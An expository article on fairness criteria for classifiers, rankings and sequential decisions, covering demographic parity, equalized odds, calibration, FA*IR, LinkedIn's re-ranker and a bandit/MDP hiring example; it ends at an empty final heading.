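# Fairness in Ranking and in Reinforcement Learning: Extending the Criteria for Fair Classification

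## Fairness criteria for classifiers and why rankings and sequential decisions need more

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how automated decisions treat different people and of how to define fair treatment exactly enough for a program to check. Banks, employers, courts and universities make decisions about people using statistical predictions, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan, do well in a job or finish a degree. Most of the formal work concerns classifiers, programs that give each person a separate yes or no. Questions about fairness predate these programs, and *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) points out that psychometricians have studied the fairness of educational tests since the 1960s. They judged the tests by how well scores predicted later performance.

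Fairness criteria for classifiers fall into two types. Group fairness requires some statistic of decisions or outcomes to be equal, or nearly equal, across groups. Usually at least one of these is a protected group, meaning people who share an attribute such as sex or race. Individual fairness requires that people who are similar in ways relevant to the task receive similar treatment.

### Criteria that compare groups

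Take a lender. Let A stand for an applicant's group, Y for the outcome (1 if the applicant would repay, 0 if not) and D for the decision (1 for a loan, 0 for a refusal). The simplest group criterion is demographic parity, also called statistical parity:

P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b)

This means that the same share of each group gets a loan, whatever its members' qualifications. The criterion makes most sense where one decision is better for everyone who receives it, such as a college place, or where people distrust the measured qualifications. *Fairness in Ranking* (Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich, 2022) gives the example of the mathematics part of the SAT, the American college admission test. In 2015 the average score was 428 for Black test-takers, 457 for Latinos, 534 for whites and 598 for Asians. Someone who attributes such gaps to unequal schooling and biased measurement has much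 more reason to want equal acceptance rates than someone who takes the scores at face value. Data on scores can't settle their disagreement, because nobody observes "true" ability.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, repeat two objections to demographic parity. A lender can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each. This can happen without malice when the lender has little data on one of the groups. Parity can also prevent a lender who knows exactly who will repay from lending to exactly those people. Suppose that 60 of 100 applicants in one group would repay, and 40 of 100 in the other. Lending to all of them and no one else gives acceptance rates of 60% and 40%. To bring both rates to 50%, the lender must refuse ten people who would repay and lend to ten who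 would default.

Their alternative is equalized odds:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 1 and for y = 0

Equalized odds requires that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in each group (equal true positive rates), and that people who would default do too (equal false positive rates). Equal opportunity requires only the first condition, which covers people with y = 1. A lender with perfect foresight satisfies both criteria. The lender who forced both groups' loan rates to 50% satisfies neither, because the true positive rates are 83% and 100%.

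The moral idea is that people who will behave alike should not fare differently because a model predicts one group's behavior badly. Hardt and colleagues describe this as moving the burden of uncertainty from the protected group to the decision maker, who then has a reason to collect better data. They also show how to repair an existing classifier without retraining it. The lender grants loans with a probability that depends on the applicant's group and original prediction. With two groups there are four such probabilities, and a linear program finds the values that equalize the odds with the least loss of accuracy.

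Calibration concerns scores rather than decisions. If S is a score that estimates the probability of the outcome, calibration within groups requires

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s, for every score s and every group a

Calibration within groups requires that, for example, about 80% of the applicants with a score of 0.8 repay in each group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) explain in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* why this counts as fairness. If a score of 0.8 meant different repayment rates for men and women, anyone using the scores would have a clear incentive to treat a man and a woman with the same score differently. Calibration suits the viewpoint of the lender, who knows an applicant's score but not whether the applicant will repay, while equalized odds suits the viewpoint of the applicants.

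These viewpoints came into public conflict in 2016 over COMPAS, a score used in American courts to predict reoffending. Here the "positive" label, high risk, is the unwelcome one. ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high risk. The tool's maker answered that Black and white defendants labelled high risk reoffended at about the same rate, a property called predictive parity. Both claims were correct. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score with predictive parity cannot have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across the groups.

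Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members who reoffend. The people with a high-risk label consist of p × (1 − FNR) reoffenders and (1 − p) × FPR others, where FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates. Predictive parity fixes the share of reoffenders among them, PPV, at the same value for both groups. Rearranging gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If PPV and FNR are equal across groups, the group with the higher base rate must have a higher false positive rate. In the data Chouldechova used, on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. As an illustration, if both groups had a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 35%, the false positive rates would be 45% for Black defendants and 28% for white defendants.

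Kleinberg and colleagues proved a matching result for scores. They asked for calibration within groups and for "balance", which means that people who turn out positive have the same average score in each group, as do people who turn out negative. These conditions can all hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p. If the average score is u for positives and v for negatives in both groups, then p = p × u + (1 − p) × v, so v/(1 − u) = p/(1 − p). The left side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal unless v = 0 and u = 1, which is perfect prediction. Even approximate versions of the conditions can hold only in populations that nearly fit one of these two cases. The result also applies when a human judge, rather than an algorithm, assigns the scores.

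Demographic parity can also conflict with equalized odds. Mitchell and colleagues report that, with a yes-or-no outcome, both can hold only if base rates are equal across groups or the score has no predictive value. Choosing among the group criteria therefore means deciding whose complaint matters most in a given setting, and that decision does not follow from the theorems.

### Treating similar people similarly

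All the criteria so far protect averages. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, wanted a promise to each person, and wrote it as

dist(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y), for every pair of people x and y

M is the decision rule. It may involve chance, so M(x) is the set of probabilities with which person x receives each possible decision. The right side, d(x, y), measures how different the two people are for the task, from 0 to 1. The left side measures how far apart their probabilities are, for instance by statistical distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all possible decisions. For a loan, this is the gap between the two applicants' chances of acceptance. If two applicants are 0.05 apart in creditworthiness, chances of 70% and 66% satisfy the condition, but chances of 70% and 62% do not.

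Randomization is essential here because a deterministic rule puts the outcomes of any accepted applicant and any refused one at the maximum distance, 1, however similar the two applicants are. A randomized rule can lower the probability of a loan gradually as applicants become less creditworthy. Treating everyone identically always satisfies the condition, so the lender still has to choose among the permitted rules. Finding the one that serves the lender best is also a linear program.

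*Fairness Through Awareness* gives several examples in which demographic parity holds but the outcome is still obviously unfair to individuals. Individual fairness guarantees parity only when the two groups are, on the whole, close to each other under the measure d.

*The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) connects the idea with Aristotle's "justice as consistency", but notes that the condition places little constraint on how people who are not similar are treated. Choosing the similarity measure d is a bigger problem. Dwork and colleagues imagined that a regulator might impose the measure or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and that it would be open to public debate and revision. Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, object that agreeing on such a measure already means solving a hard problem of fairness. That seems right, and it is the main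 reason group criteria dominate in practice despite their conflicts.

These comparisons miss another kind of complaint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes whether a person is treated as well as others from whether she is treated as she should be. A lender who refuses everyone satisfies demographic parity, equalized odds and individual fairness, but every applicant who would have repaid still has cause to complain.

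### Eight applicants in a line

A ranking gives each person a place in a list instead of a yes or no. Zehlike and colleagues use an example of eight invented college applicants, four men and four women. Each has a school grade average and two test results on a scale from 1 to 5, and the sum is the applicant's score. An admissions officer will interview the top four, in order.

| Rank | By score | Equal shares in the top four | Balance at every step |
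|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b (man, 14) | b (man, 14) | b (man, 14) |
| 2 | c (man, 12) | c (man, 12) | d (woman, 11) |
| 3 | d (woman, 11) | d (woman, 11) | c (man, 12) |
| 4 | e (man, 10) | f (woman, 8) | f (woman, 8) |
| 5 | f (woman, 8) | e (man, 10) | e (man, 10) |
| 6 | k (woman, 7) | k (woman, 7) | k (woman, 7) |
| 7 | l (man, 6) | l (man, 6) | l (man, 6) |
| 8 | o (woman, 4) | o (woman, 4) | o (woman, 4) |

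Sorting by score gives three men and one woman an interview, although half the pool are women. Swapping e and f puts two men and two women in the top four. If only getting an interview mattered, this swap would be enough, because it satisfies demographic parity by giving interviews to half the men and half the women.

But the officer interviews in order, and both men still come first. Demographic parity on selection is the same for all 24 possible orders of the four selected people. The last column therefore also swaps c and d, so that every prefix of the top four (the first one, two, three or four names) is split as evenly as its length allows.

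Order matters because of position bias. People read from the top, so lower ranks get less attention regardless of who or what occupies them. Ranking researchers commonly model this by dividing the score at rank i by log₂(i + 1), so that the first place counts fully, the second 63%, the third 50% and the fourth 43%. The plain sum of the top four scores is 47 in the original order and 45 in both of the others. The discounted sums are 31.4, 30.5 and 30.4. Swapping c and d therefore leaves the plain sum unchanged and lowers the discounted sum by about 0.1, while moving a woman from third place to second. Later criteria use exposure, which is an item's expected attention given the ranks it may occupy.

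The example also shows that a ranking, unlike a classifier, cannot move one person up without moving someone else down. A lender who reconsiders a refusal can approve that applicant without changing any other decision. If an admissions officer moves f up to fourth place, e drops to fifth and loses the interview despite scoring two points higher than f. Even if two candidates are equally good, a list without ties must put one above the other. An individual fairness criterion that requires similar treatment of c and d, whose scores differ by one point, cannot hold exactly in any single list, because each rank receives a different amount of attention. It can hold on average if the list varies from one viewer to the next.

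What counts as "good" also depends on the target. In the same invented data, a second model predicts each applicant's results in the humanities. It ranks applicant k first, although k is sixth by total score, and places b and c joint last. People choose what counts as merit, which is the quantity that a criterion accepts as grounds for better treatment.

### One firm, hiring month after month

Sequential decisions raise different problems. Suppose a firm hires one graduate a month from either of two colleges. It has hired 40 people from the old college, and 28 did well. It has hired two from the new college, and one did well. Most of the new college's students belong to a protected group.

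This is a multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. The firm repeatedly picks an option (an "arm", here a college) and receives a reward, say 1 if the recruit does well and 0 if not. It learns only about the option it picked. A firm that always follows the better average, 70% against 50%, may never return to the new college. Its estimate for that college would then always be based on two people, even if the true success rate there is 80%. To find out, the firm has to explore, which means sometimes choosing the option that currently looks worse to learn more about it.

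Chouldechova and Roth ask whether exploration burdens one group more than others, and whether refusing to experiment on anybody slows learning so much that it causes other unfairness. Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* that an exploring system can give different answers to two applicants with identical files, which some anti-discrimination law may not allow. They still favour exploring in proportion to uncertainty, because least is known about the groups that lenders or employers used to exclude. In their simulations, simple exploration of this kind improved fairness measures without a built-in fairness constraint and without reducing utility. Because the data were artificial, the result shows that the effect is possible but not how large it would be in a real bank or firm.

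A bandit problem assumes that the firm's situation stays the same from month to month, while a Markov decision process (MDP) allows it to change. *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* (2023) describes an MDP as having four parts: states, actions, a transition function giving the probability of each next state, and a reward function. The next state can depend only on the current state and the action.

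Suppose the firm has now learned the odds. Graduates of the old college succeed 70% of the time, whether or not the firm has hired from the new college. The first recruit from the new college succeeds half the time, because nobody on the staff knows how to train its graduates. Assume that this recruit stays and helps later ones, who succeed 90% of the time. The two states are "no new-college graduate on the staff" and "at least one", and the actions are to hire from one college or the other.

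A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The return is the total reward over time, usually with a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a success next month counts nine-tenths as much as a success now. Always hiring from the old college has an expected return of 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.81 × 0.7 + ... = 7. Always hiring from the new college brings 0.5 in the first month, and the rewards from the second month on are worth 9 as of that month, so the expected return is 0.5 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.6.

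An action value, or Q-value, is the expected return from taking an action in a state and following a given policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × Σ T(s, a, s′) × V(s′)

R is the immediate reward, T is the probability of moving to state s′, and V(s′) is the expected return from s′ under the policy. If a firm hires once from the new college and then goes back to the old one permanently, that hire is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.8, less than the 7 it would get by never trying the new college. If the firm follows the best policy, the same hire is worth 8.6, and a month's delay lowers that to 8.44. If γ is below one half, the firm does best never to hire from the new college.

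Which candidate is better therefore depends on how far ahead the firm looks and on what it does next, and a criterion that ties treatment to merit has to specify both. A firm that knows T and R can compute the best policy directly. Otherwise it has to learn by trial and error, which is reinforcement learning. Some researchers reserve that term for problems with changing states, but Lee and colleagues follow the common textbook practice of applying it to bandits too.

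### Where the classifier's assumptions fail

The classification criteria rest on assumptions that are easy to overlook because they seem harmless for a single batch of loans. Mitchell and colleagues observe that the usual evaluation of a predictive model treats decisions as separate from one another and all made at once.

Fairness criteria for classifiers usually assume that separate decisions do not affect each other. This can be false even in lending, since refusing a loan to one member of a family may change whether another can repay. It is always false in ranking, because moving one item up moves another down. The assumption can also fail when several systems interact. Chouldechova and Roth report from early studies of how fair components combine that each bidder in an advertising auction may bid fairly by some criterion, yet the resulting allocation of advertisements may satisfy none.

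A fairness criterion applied to a single decision can miss disparities that accumulate over several. If job applicants must pass three stages, and one group passes each at 80% of the other group's rate, it passes all three at about 51% of the other group's rate. Repeated decisions also determine which outcomes are observed. Equal opportunity compares approval rates among applicants who would repay, but a bank never learns which of the applicants it refused would have repaid. It can assume that they would all have defaulted, or apply a model fitted to its borrowers to people quite unlike them. Both approaches can give wrong estimates, and the error is likely to be worst for groups that the bank has seldom served.

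Finally, the criteria treat the base rates, the scores and the pool of applicants as fixed, but decisions change all three. A lower bar for college admission can raise a group's later qualifications, because more of its children grow up with educated parents and because effort is more likely to lead to admission. Police who patrol where past arrests were high will make more arrests there, and a model trained on those arrests will direct patrols to the same places. A favourable decision can also harm the person who receives it. *Fairness Through Counterfactual Utilities* (2021) gives the example of a loan to somebody who then defaults. Such delayed harm can fall more heavily on one group even when approval rates are equal.

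It is hard to know how much such effects matter in a given setting. Chouldechova and Roth warned in 2018 that models of these dynamics gave predictions that were sensitive to their particular assumptions. In 2026, Lee and colleagues still found less work on fairness and uncertainty in online settings than on classifiers, even though lenders and employers usually decide about people one after another and learn from the results.

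## Group shares at every rank: job searches on XING and LinkedIn

The admissions officer's last list balanced men and women at every step from the top down. The same concern arises on job sites, where a recruiter who stops at the tenth name can see almost nobody of one sex even if the full list of 40 is proportional. Researchers have therefore extended demographic parity from a single comparison to a series, one for each prefix of the list.

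### Measuring and limiting the shares

Yang and Stoyanovich (2016), in *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs*, proposed several measures that compare a protected group's share of the top 10, the top 20 and so on with its share of the whole list. Their simplest measure is the normalized discounted difference, rND. For a list of N people it is

rND = (1/Z) × Σ (1/log₂ i) × |share of the top i − share of the whole list|, summed over i = 10, 20, ..., N

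Dividing by log₂ i gives more weight to gaps near the top, with a weight of 0.30 for a gap in the top 10 and 0.19 for a gap in the top 40. Z is the largest sum possible for a list of this size and composition, so the result ranges from 0, when shares are equal at every cutoff, to 1. A variant called rKL replaces the plain difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and can handle more than two groups.

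Yang and Stoyanovich ranked nearly 7,000 defendants by their COMPAS scores for reoffending. With Black defendants as the protected group, rND was 0.44 and rKL was 0.17. Ranking the same people by their number of prior arrests gave 0.23 and 0.04. Lower values mean a fairer ranking, but these numbers are hard to interpret on their own, because rND fell by about half and rKL by about three quarters. rND also uses absolute differences, so it does not show whether a group is crowded at the top or at the bottom.

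*Ranking with Fairness Constraints* (Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi, 2017) builds the group shares into the list from the start, instead of measuring them once the list is finished. The user sets the smallest and largest number of items allowed from each group in every prefix. A program then looks for the most valuable list within these bounds, where an item is worth more at a higher rank.

If each item belongs to only one group, the program can find the best list efficiently. But when groups overlap and items can have three properties each, such as a sex, an ethnicity and an age bracket, even deciding whether any list satisfies the bounds is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Celis and colleagues give a fast approximation for cases with only upper bounds and plenty of suitable items. For items with up to three properties, it guarantees at least a fifth of the best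 possible value, though it may exceed an upper bound by a factor of two. Celis and colleagues expect better results on real data than these worst-case figures.

### FA\*IR: a coin-toss test for every prefix

Celis and colleagues let the user set the bounds. Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues (2017) derive them in *FA\*IR* from a single target share, p, and a statistical test.

FA\*IR treats a list as fair if it was filled from the top by tossing a biased coin. With probability p, the next place goes to the best remaining protected candidate, and otherwise it goes to the best remaining unprotected one. Yang and Stoyanovich had earlier used this procedure to generate test data. A fair list may still contain few protected candidates near the top by chance, so the test rejects a prefix only if the procedure would rarely produce so few.

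Suppose that x of the first k candidates are protected. The chance that the coin gives x or fewer is the cumulative binomial probability

F(x; k, p) = Σ C(k, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʲ, summed over j = 0, 1, ..., x

C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j places out of k. The prefix passes if F(x; k, p) is greater than a chosen significance level α, and the list passes if every prefix does. For given p and α, this fixes the minimum number of protected candidates at each rank. With α = 0.1, a list must include its first four protected candidates by these ranks:

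| Target share p | First candidate | Second candidate | Third candidate | Fourth candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | rank 7 | rank 12 | rank 16 | rank 21 |
| 0.4 | rank 5 | rank 9 | rank 12 | rank 15 |
| 0.5 | rank 4 | rank 7 | rank 9 | rank 12 |

The test is lenient. In the earlier example of eight college applicants, half of them women, sorting by score put three men and one woman in the top four. If a fair coin decided whether each of the four places went to a man or a woman, there would be one woman or none 31% of the time, so the list passes with p = 0.5.

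### Three searches on XING

In January 2017 Zehlike and colleagues collected the top 40 profiles for 54 searches on XING, a career site that recruiters use mainly in German-speaking countries. They chose three searches in which the mix of men and women in the top 10 differed clearly from the mix in the top 40. These lists illustrate the problem but don't show how common it was on XING. The protected group in each list is the sex in the minority, which is men in the search for market research analysts.

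| Search | Protected group | Share of top 40 | Number in top 10 | Result with p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economist | women | 27% | 1 (rank 1) | fails at rank 9 |
| Market research analyst | men | 43% | 2 (the second by rank 8) | passes |
| Copywriter | women | 27% | 1 (rank 7) | fails at rank 5 |

With p = 0.4 and α = 0.1, a list needs at least one protected candidate by rank 5, because the chance of having none in the first five places is 0.6⁵ = 0.078, which is below α. It needs a second by rank 9, because the chance of having at most one in the first nine is 0.6⁹ + 9 × 0.4 × 0.6⁸ = 0.071. The copywriter list has no woman until rank 7, so it fails at rank 5. The economist list starts with a woman and passes at rank 5, but she is the only one in the top 10, so it fails at rank 9. Both lists have one woman in the top 10, so checking only that total would give the same result for both.

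### Correcting for repeated tests

This calculation leaves out a correction. A list has to pass at every rank, so each additional test is another chance for a fair list to fail by bad luck. With p = 0.4, a coin-toss list has a 7.8% chance of failing by rank 5. It can also fail at rank 9, by having exactly one protected candidate in the first five places and none in the next four, which adds 5 × 0.4 × 0.6⁸ = 3.4%. The test therefore rejects 11% of fair lists by rank 10, and 14% by rank 12, although α is 10%.

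Šidák's correction, a standard remedy for repeated tests, would lower the significance level of each test from 0.1 to 0.0026 for 40 ranks. It assumes that the tests are independent, but prefixes overlap heavily and a list that passes at rank 20 will probably pass at rank 21, so the correction is far too strict. FA\*IR instead calculates the exact probability that a fair list passes. It divides the ranks into blocks, each ending where the minimum rises by one. With p = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the blocks end at ranks 4, 7, 9 and 12. The program works through the blocks in order, keeping the probability of each count that has passed so far and dropping those below the minimum, then adds up the probabilities that remain.

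The program then searches for the significance level for each test that makes the overall rejection rate equal to α. For p = 0.5, this level is 0.031 for a list of 40 and 0.0096 for a list of 1,000. On the list of 40, the correction moves the first required candidate from rank 4 to rank 5. When the list is short and the target is low, no level gives a rate of exactly α, because counts can only change by whole people. Among the cases Zehlike and colleagues tabulate, this happens for lists of 40 with p of 0.4 or less.

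### Building the list from two queues

The ranking algorithm puts protected candidates in one queue and all others in a second, each sorted by score. At each rank, it compares the number of protected candidates placed so far with the minimum for that rank. If the number is below the minimum, the algorithm takes the best protected candidate. Otherwise, it takes the higher-scoring of the two candidates at the heads of the queues.

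If XING's order reflects the copywriters' scores and we use the uncorrected minimums for p = 0.4, the first four men keep their places. The minimum rises to one woman at rank 5, so the algorithm moves the woman at rank 7 up to 5, and the men at ranks 5 and 6 each drop one place. The man at rank 8 stays. The minimum rises to two women at rank 9, so the algorithm puts the highest-scoring woman from below the top 10 at that rank. The man at rank 9 drops to 10, and the man at rank 10 drops out of the top 10.

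Zehlike and colleagues measure the harm of such changes by how much the worst-treated individual loses. A candidate suffers a loss when someone with a lower score ranks above him, and the loss is the difference between his score and the lowest score above him. They measure the largest loss separately for people left out of the list (selection utility) and people on it (ordering utility). They prove that FA\*IR's list has the smallest possible selection loss of all lists that meet the minimums and keep each group in score order. It also has the smallest ordering loss of the lists that tie for the smallest selection loss.

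The proof relies on the fact that if each group stays in score order, two lists with the same number of protected candidates contain the same people. Selection loss therefore depends only on that number, and FA\*IR never places a lower-scoring protected candidate unless a minimum requires it. Any loss falls on someone outside the protected group. The guarantee holds only if there are enough protected candidates to fill the minimums. Otherwise, the bottom of the list may fail the test.

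Zehlike and colleagues tried the algorithm on COMPAS scores, German credit ratings, simulated SAT results and the XING profiles. On COMPAS they ranked the 1,000 people least likely to reoffend, as if for a pardon. The table compares FA\*IR with sorting by score alone. NDCG is the previous section's discounted sum of scores, divided by its highest possible value.

| Data and protected group | Share of the data | Share of list, by score | Share of list, FA\*IR | NDCG | Places lost by the worst-treated person |
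|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, Black defendants | 51% | 25% | 46% (p = 0.5) | 0.986 | 319 |
| German credit, under 25 | 15% | 9% | 15% (p = 0.2) | 0.998 | 7 |
| German credit, under 35 | 55% | 24% | 50% (p = 0.6) | 0.991 | 30 |
| SAT, women | 53% | 49% | 57% (p = 0.6) | 0.9996 | 365 |

FA\*IR reduces the ranking's overall quality very little, but it can move one person down many places. In the SAT list of 1,500, NDCG falls by less than a thousandth while one person drops 365 places. Many test-takers have nearly the same score, so a small difference in points covers many ranks. An older method, which adjusts the protected group's scores until their distribution matches everyone else's, usually caused larger losses than FA\*IR, although it did better on the SAT data.

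The XING experiment is weaker evidence for FA\*IR than it seems. The researchers did not have XING's own scores, so they calculated their own by multiplying months of work and education by profile views. FA\*IR reached its targets with no loss because sorting by this score already met the minimums.

### LinkedIn's re-ranker

LinkedIn's search tool for recruiters had a similar imbalance on a much larger scale. According to MIT Technology Review's *LinkedIn's job-matching AI was biased. The company's solution?* (2021), the company's algorithms ranked candidates partly by how likely they were to apply for a job or answer a recruiter. The algorithms referred more men than women because men tend to pursue new openings more aggressively.

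*Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes the program that LinkedIn added to counteract this. For each search, the program calculates the proportions of men and women among all members who match the recruiter's criteria, using gender that LinkedIn has inferred. These proportions become the targets. If women make up 30% of the matching members, they should make up about 30% of the top k results, for every k. More precisely, the number of top k results from a group with target share p must be between p × k rounded down and p × k rounded up.

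LinkedIn's algorithm, DetGreedy, works much like FA\*IR. If a group is about to fall below its minimum, the next place goes to that group's best candidate. Otherwise it goes to the best candidate from any group still below its maximum. LinkedIn's bounds are much tighter than FA\*IR's because they don't allow for chance. With p = 0.5, they require a woman by rank 2 and a second by rank 4. For the eight college applicants, DetGreedy produces the list that balanced men and women at every step, while FA\*IR keeps the original order.

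DetGreedy can get stuck when there are four or more groups. Suppose that two groups have targets of 40% each and two have targets of 10% each. If the two best candidates come from the small groups, DetGreedy puts them at ranks 1 and 2. By rank 3, each large group must have a member, but only one place is left.

Geyik and colleagues designed three alternatives to DetGreedy. DetCons favours the group whose minimum will rise soonest. DetRelaxed does the same but uses scores to choose among groups whose minimums rise at the same rank. DetConstSort waits until a group's minimum rises, adds a candidate from that group, and moves that candidate up past lower-scoring people as long as nobody drops below the last rank their group's minimum permits. Of the three, only DetConstSort has been proved to always meet the minimums, but the other two also met them in every simulated ranking, with a million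 rankings for each number of groups from two to ten. DetGreedy kept the highest scores near the top. LinkedIn chose it because it was simple and because gender, as LinkedIn recorded it, had at most three values, for which DetGreedy provably always meets the minimums.

LinkedIn tested the system for three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of recruiters. A random half saw re-ranked results, and the rest saw the original order.

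| Measure | Original order | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Searches in which every gender met its minimum at every rank | 33% | 95% |
| Average MinSkew in the top 100 | −0.259 | −0.011 |
| Messages sent to candidates, and messages accepted | (baseline) | within 1% of the baseline |

Skew is the natural logarithm of the ratio of a group's share of the top k to its target share. If men are 40% of the qualified candidates and 20% of the top 100, their skew is ln 0.5, or −0.69. MinSkew is the lowest skew of any group. The averages in the table mean that the less favoured gender typically had about 77% of its target share before re-ranking and 99% afterwards. LinkedIn then extended the system to all its recruiters worldwide.

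The lack of change in messages is the most informative result because it suggests that proportional lists do recruiters little harm. The improvement in the shares mainly confirms that the algorithm works as designed. Neither result shows whether recruiters contacted or hired more women, since the published message counts combine men and women.

LinkedIn later changed how it described this kind of intervention. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain et al., 2023) divides fairness into "equal AI treatment" and "product equity". Equal treatment, the default standard for the models behind recruiter search, means predictive parity at every score. Representative re-ranking falls under product equity, as do other features that a product team may add to change outcomes. One of these is the "diversity nudge", which tells recruiters when their results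 are unbalanced. LinkedIn launched it in August 2022 (Thier, 2022, *Corporate America is still too male*).

An outside audit suggests that the imbalance persists. In *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) ran the same searches on five consecutive days and inferred the gender and race of the people listed. They found minority groups under-represented in the early ranks of many searches. Some groups' positions also fluctuated more from day to day, which matters when a recruiter returns to a search. The researchers could not see inside LinkedIn's system, and their demographic labels contain errors. The paper describes DetGreedy as LinkedIn's method "as of 2019" and notes that the system may have changed since. The findings are therefore evidence about LinkedIn's search results but only weak evidence about the re-ranker.

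Behzad and colleagues add that some disparities in the early ranks may be impossible to remove. One reason is that LinkedIn's rule rounds down each group's minimum. A group that makes up 3% of the qualified candidates has a minimum of zero until rank 34, so a recruiter could read the first page of 25 names without seeing any of its members.

### Whether employers choose differently

Moving people up a list helps them only if employers then choose them. Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020) tested this in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* with 1,079 crowd workers acting as employers. The profiles came from TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and were arranged in three lists, each with seven men and three women. Each participant saw all three lists, randomly paired with three jobs (moving assistance, event staffing and shopping), and picked four people from each in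 order of preference. All ten candidates on a list fitted on one screen.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to see TaskRabbit's order, a random order, or an order that DetGreedy produced with a target of 42% women, the share of women on TaskRabbit. The DetGreedy order put the women at ranks 2, 4 and 6. The table gives the percentage of women among first choices and, after the slash, among all four choices.

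| Job | TaskRabbit's order | Random order | DetGreedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving assistance | 10.3 / 23.3 | 22.0 / 27.3 | 27.7 / 28.5 |
| Event staffing | 15.6 / 29.9 | 22.3 / 30.5 | 28.7 / 32.4 |
| Shopping | 20.7 / 28.5 | 24.5 / 31.3 | 27.8 / 32.9 |

Re-ranking had a large effect on first choices, which matter most when an employer hires one person, and a small effect on the full set of four. But a random order achieved between half and two thirds of the gain in first choices, so much of the benefit came from breaking up TaskRabbit's order, in which most of the women were in the bottom half. Sühr and colleagues deliberately chose lists of this kind, so the effect on an average TaskRabbit search would probably be smaller.

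The effect of re-ranking also depended on the candidates. It worked best where men and women had similar profiles but TaskRabbit had placed all the women at the bottom. It made less difference in a list where the men had completed far more tasks than the women. In another list, the women's profiles were as good as the men's or better, and participants often chose women even before re-ranking. When that list was used for event staffing, women's share of the four choices fell slightly after re-ranking, from 49.2% to 46.9%.

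Sühr and colleagues also swapped the genders on the profiles, so that each list had seven women and three men. With DetGreedy, the three men received 30.9% of the choices for moving assistance, compared with 28.5% for three women with the same records. For event staffing and shopping, the women's share was four to five percentage points higher than the men's. Employers who prefer one sex for a job can thus offset part of a ranking's effect. Crowd workers with a 15-cent bonus don't represent real employers well, because real employers face the consequences of a bad choice, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size.

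### Who sets the target share

The test result depends heavily on the target p. All three XING lists pass the uncorrected test with p = 0.3, one passes with p = 0.4, and none pass with p = 0.5. There is no statistical basis for choosing among these values. Zehlike and colleagues expect the user to take p from an outside source, such as a law or a voluntary commitment. They mention Spain's rule that at least 40% of candidates in larger voting districts must be women, and the American goal that 12% of workers in federal agencies be people with disabilities. They also expect the user to know already that the original ranking is unjustified, since the algorithm cannot detect this.

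LinkedIn's target is the mix of men and women among people who match the search. Geyik and colleagues argue that this corresponds to equal opportunity, because qualified men and women then have the same chance of appearing near the top. Using the mix among all members would correspond to demographic parity. The argument depends on counting everyone who matches a recruiter's filters as qualified and everyone else as unqualified. A filter for ten years of continuous experience would lower women's share of the pool if more women than men had taken career breaks, and the re-ranker would reproduce that lower share.

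Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a recruiter's search returns 80 men and 20 women. If women are 20% of the qualified people, equal treatment justifies the result. Someone who thinks that past barriers kept women from qualifying, or that the stated requirements are too narrow, may want more than 20%, which would mean treating candidates differently because of their gender. Zehlike and colleagues (2022) point out in their survey that fairness, unlike a purely technical notion of diversity, always rests on values. This reliance on values is a limit of the method but hardly a reason to reject it, since a ranking without a target also produces some share of women, which nobody has to defend in public.

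The law may restrict the choice further. Cai (2026), in *Generalizing Fair Top-k Selection*, warns that adjusting a list after scoring can amount to applying different selection criteria to different groups. He cites *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the 2009 case in which the US Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out a promotion test because of the racial make-up of those who did well. He instead looks for a single scoring formula for everyone that gives acceptable shares. In his example, a college weights school grades and SAT scores equally and finds 150 women and 30 Black applicants in its top 500, but it wants at least 200 and 50. Shifting the weights to 60% for grades and 40% for the SAT might meet both targets.

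Cai proves that finding such a formula is NP-hard when there are many protected groups, even with only two attributes to weight. The difficulty arises when many applicants have the same score at the cutoff, because the program must then determine whether any way of breaking the ties satisfies every group's bounds at once. Earlier work had overlooked this. The problem is manageable when the numbers of places and groups are both small. A common formula also does not settle the moral question, because the college would still be choosing its weights with the resulting shares in mind.

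### What the counts leave out

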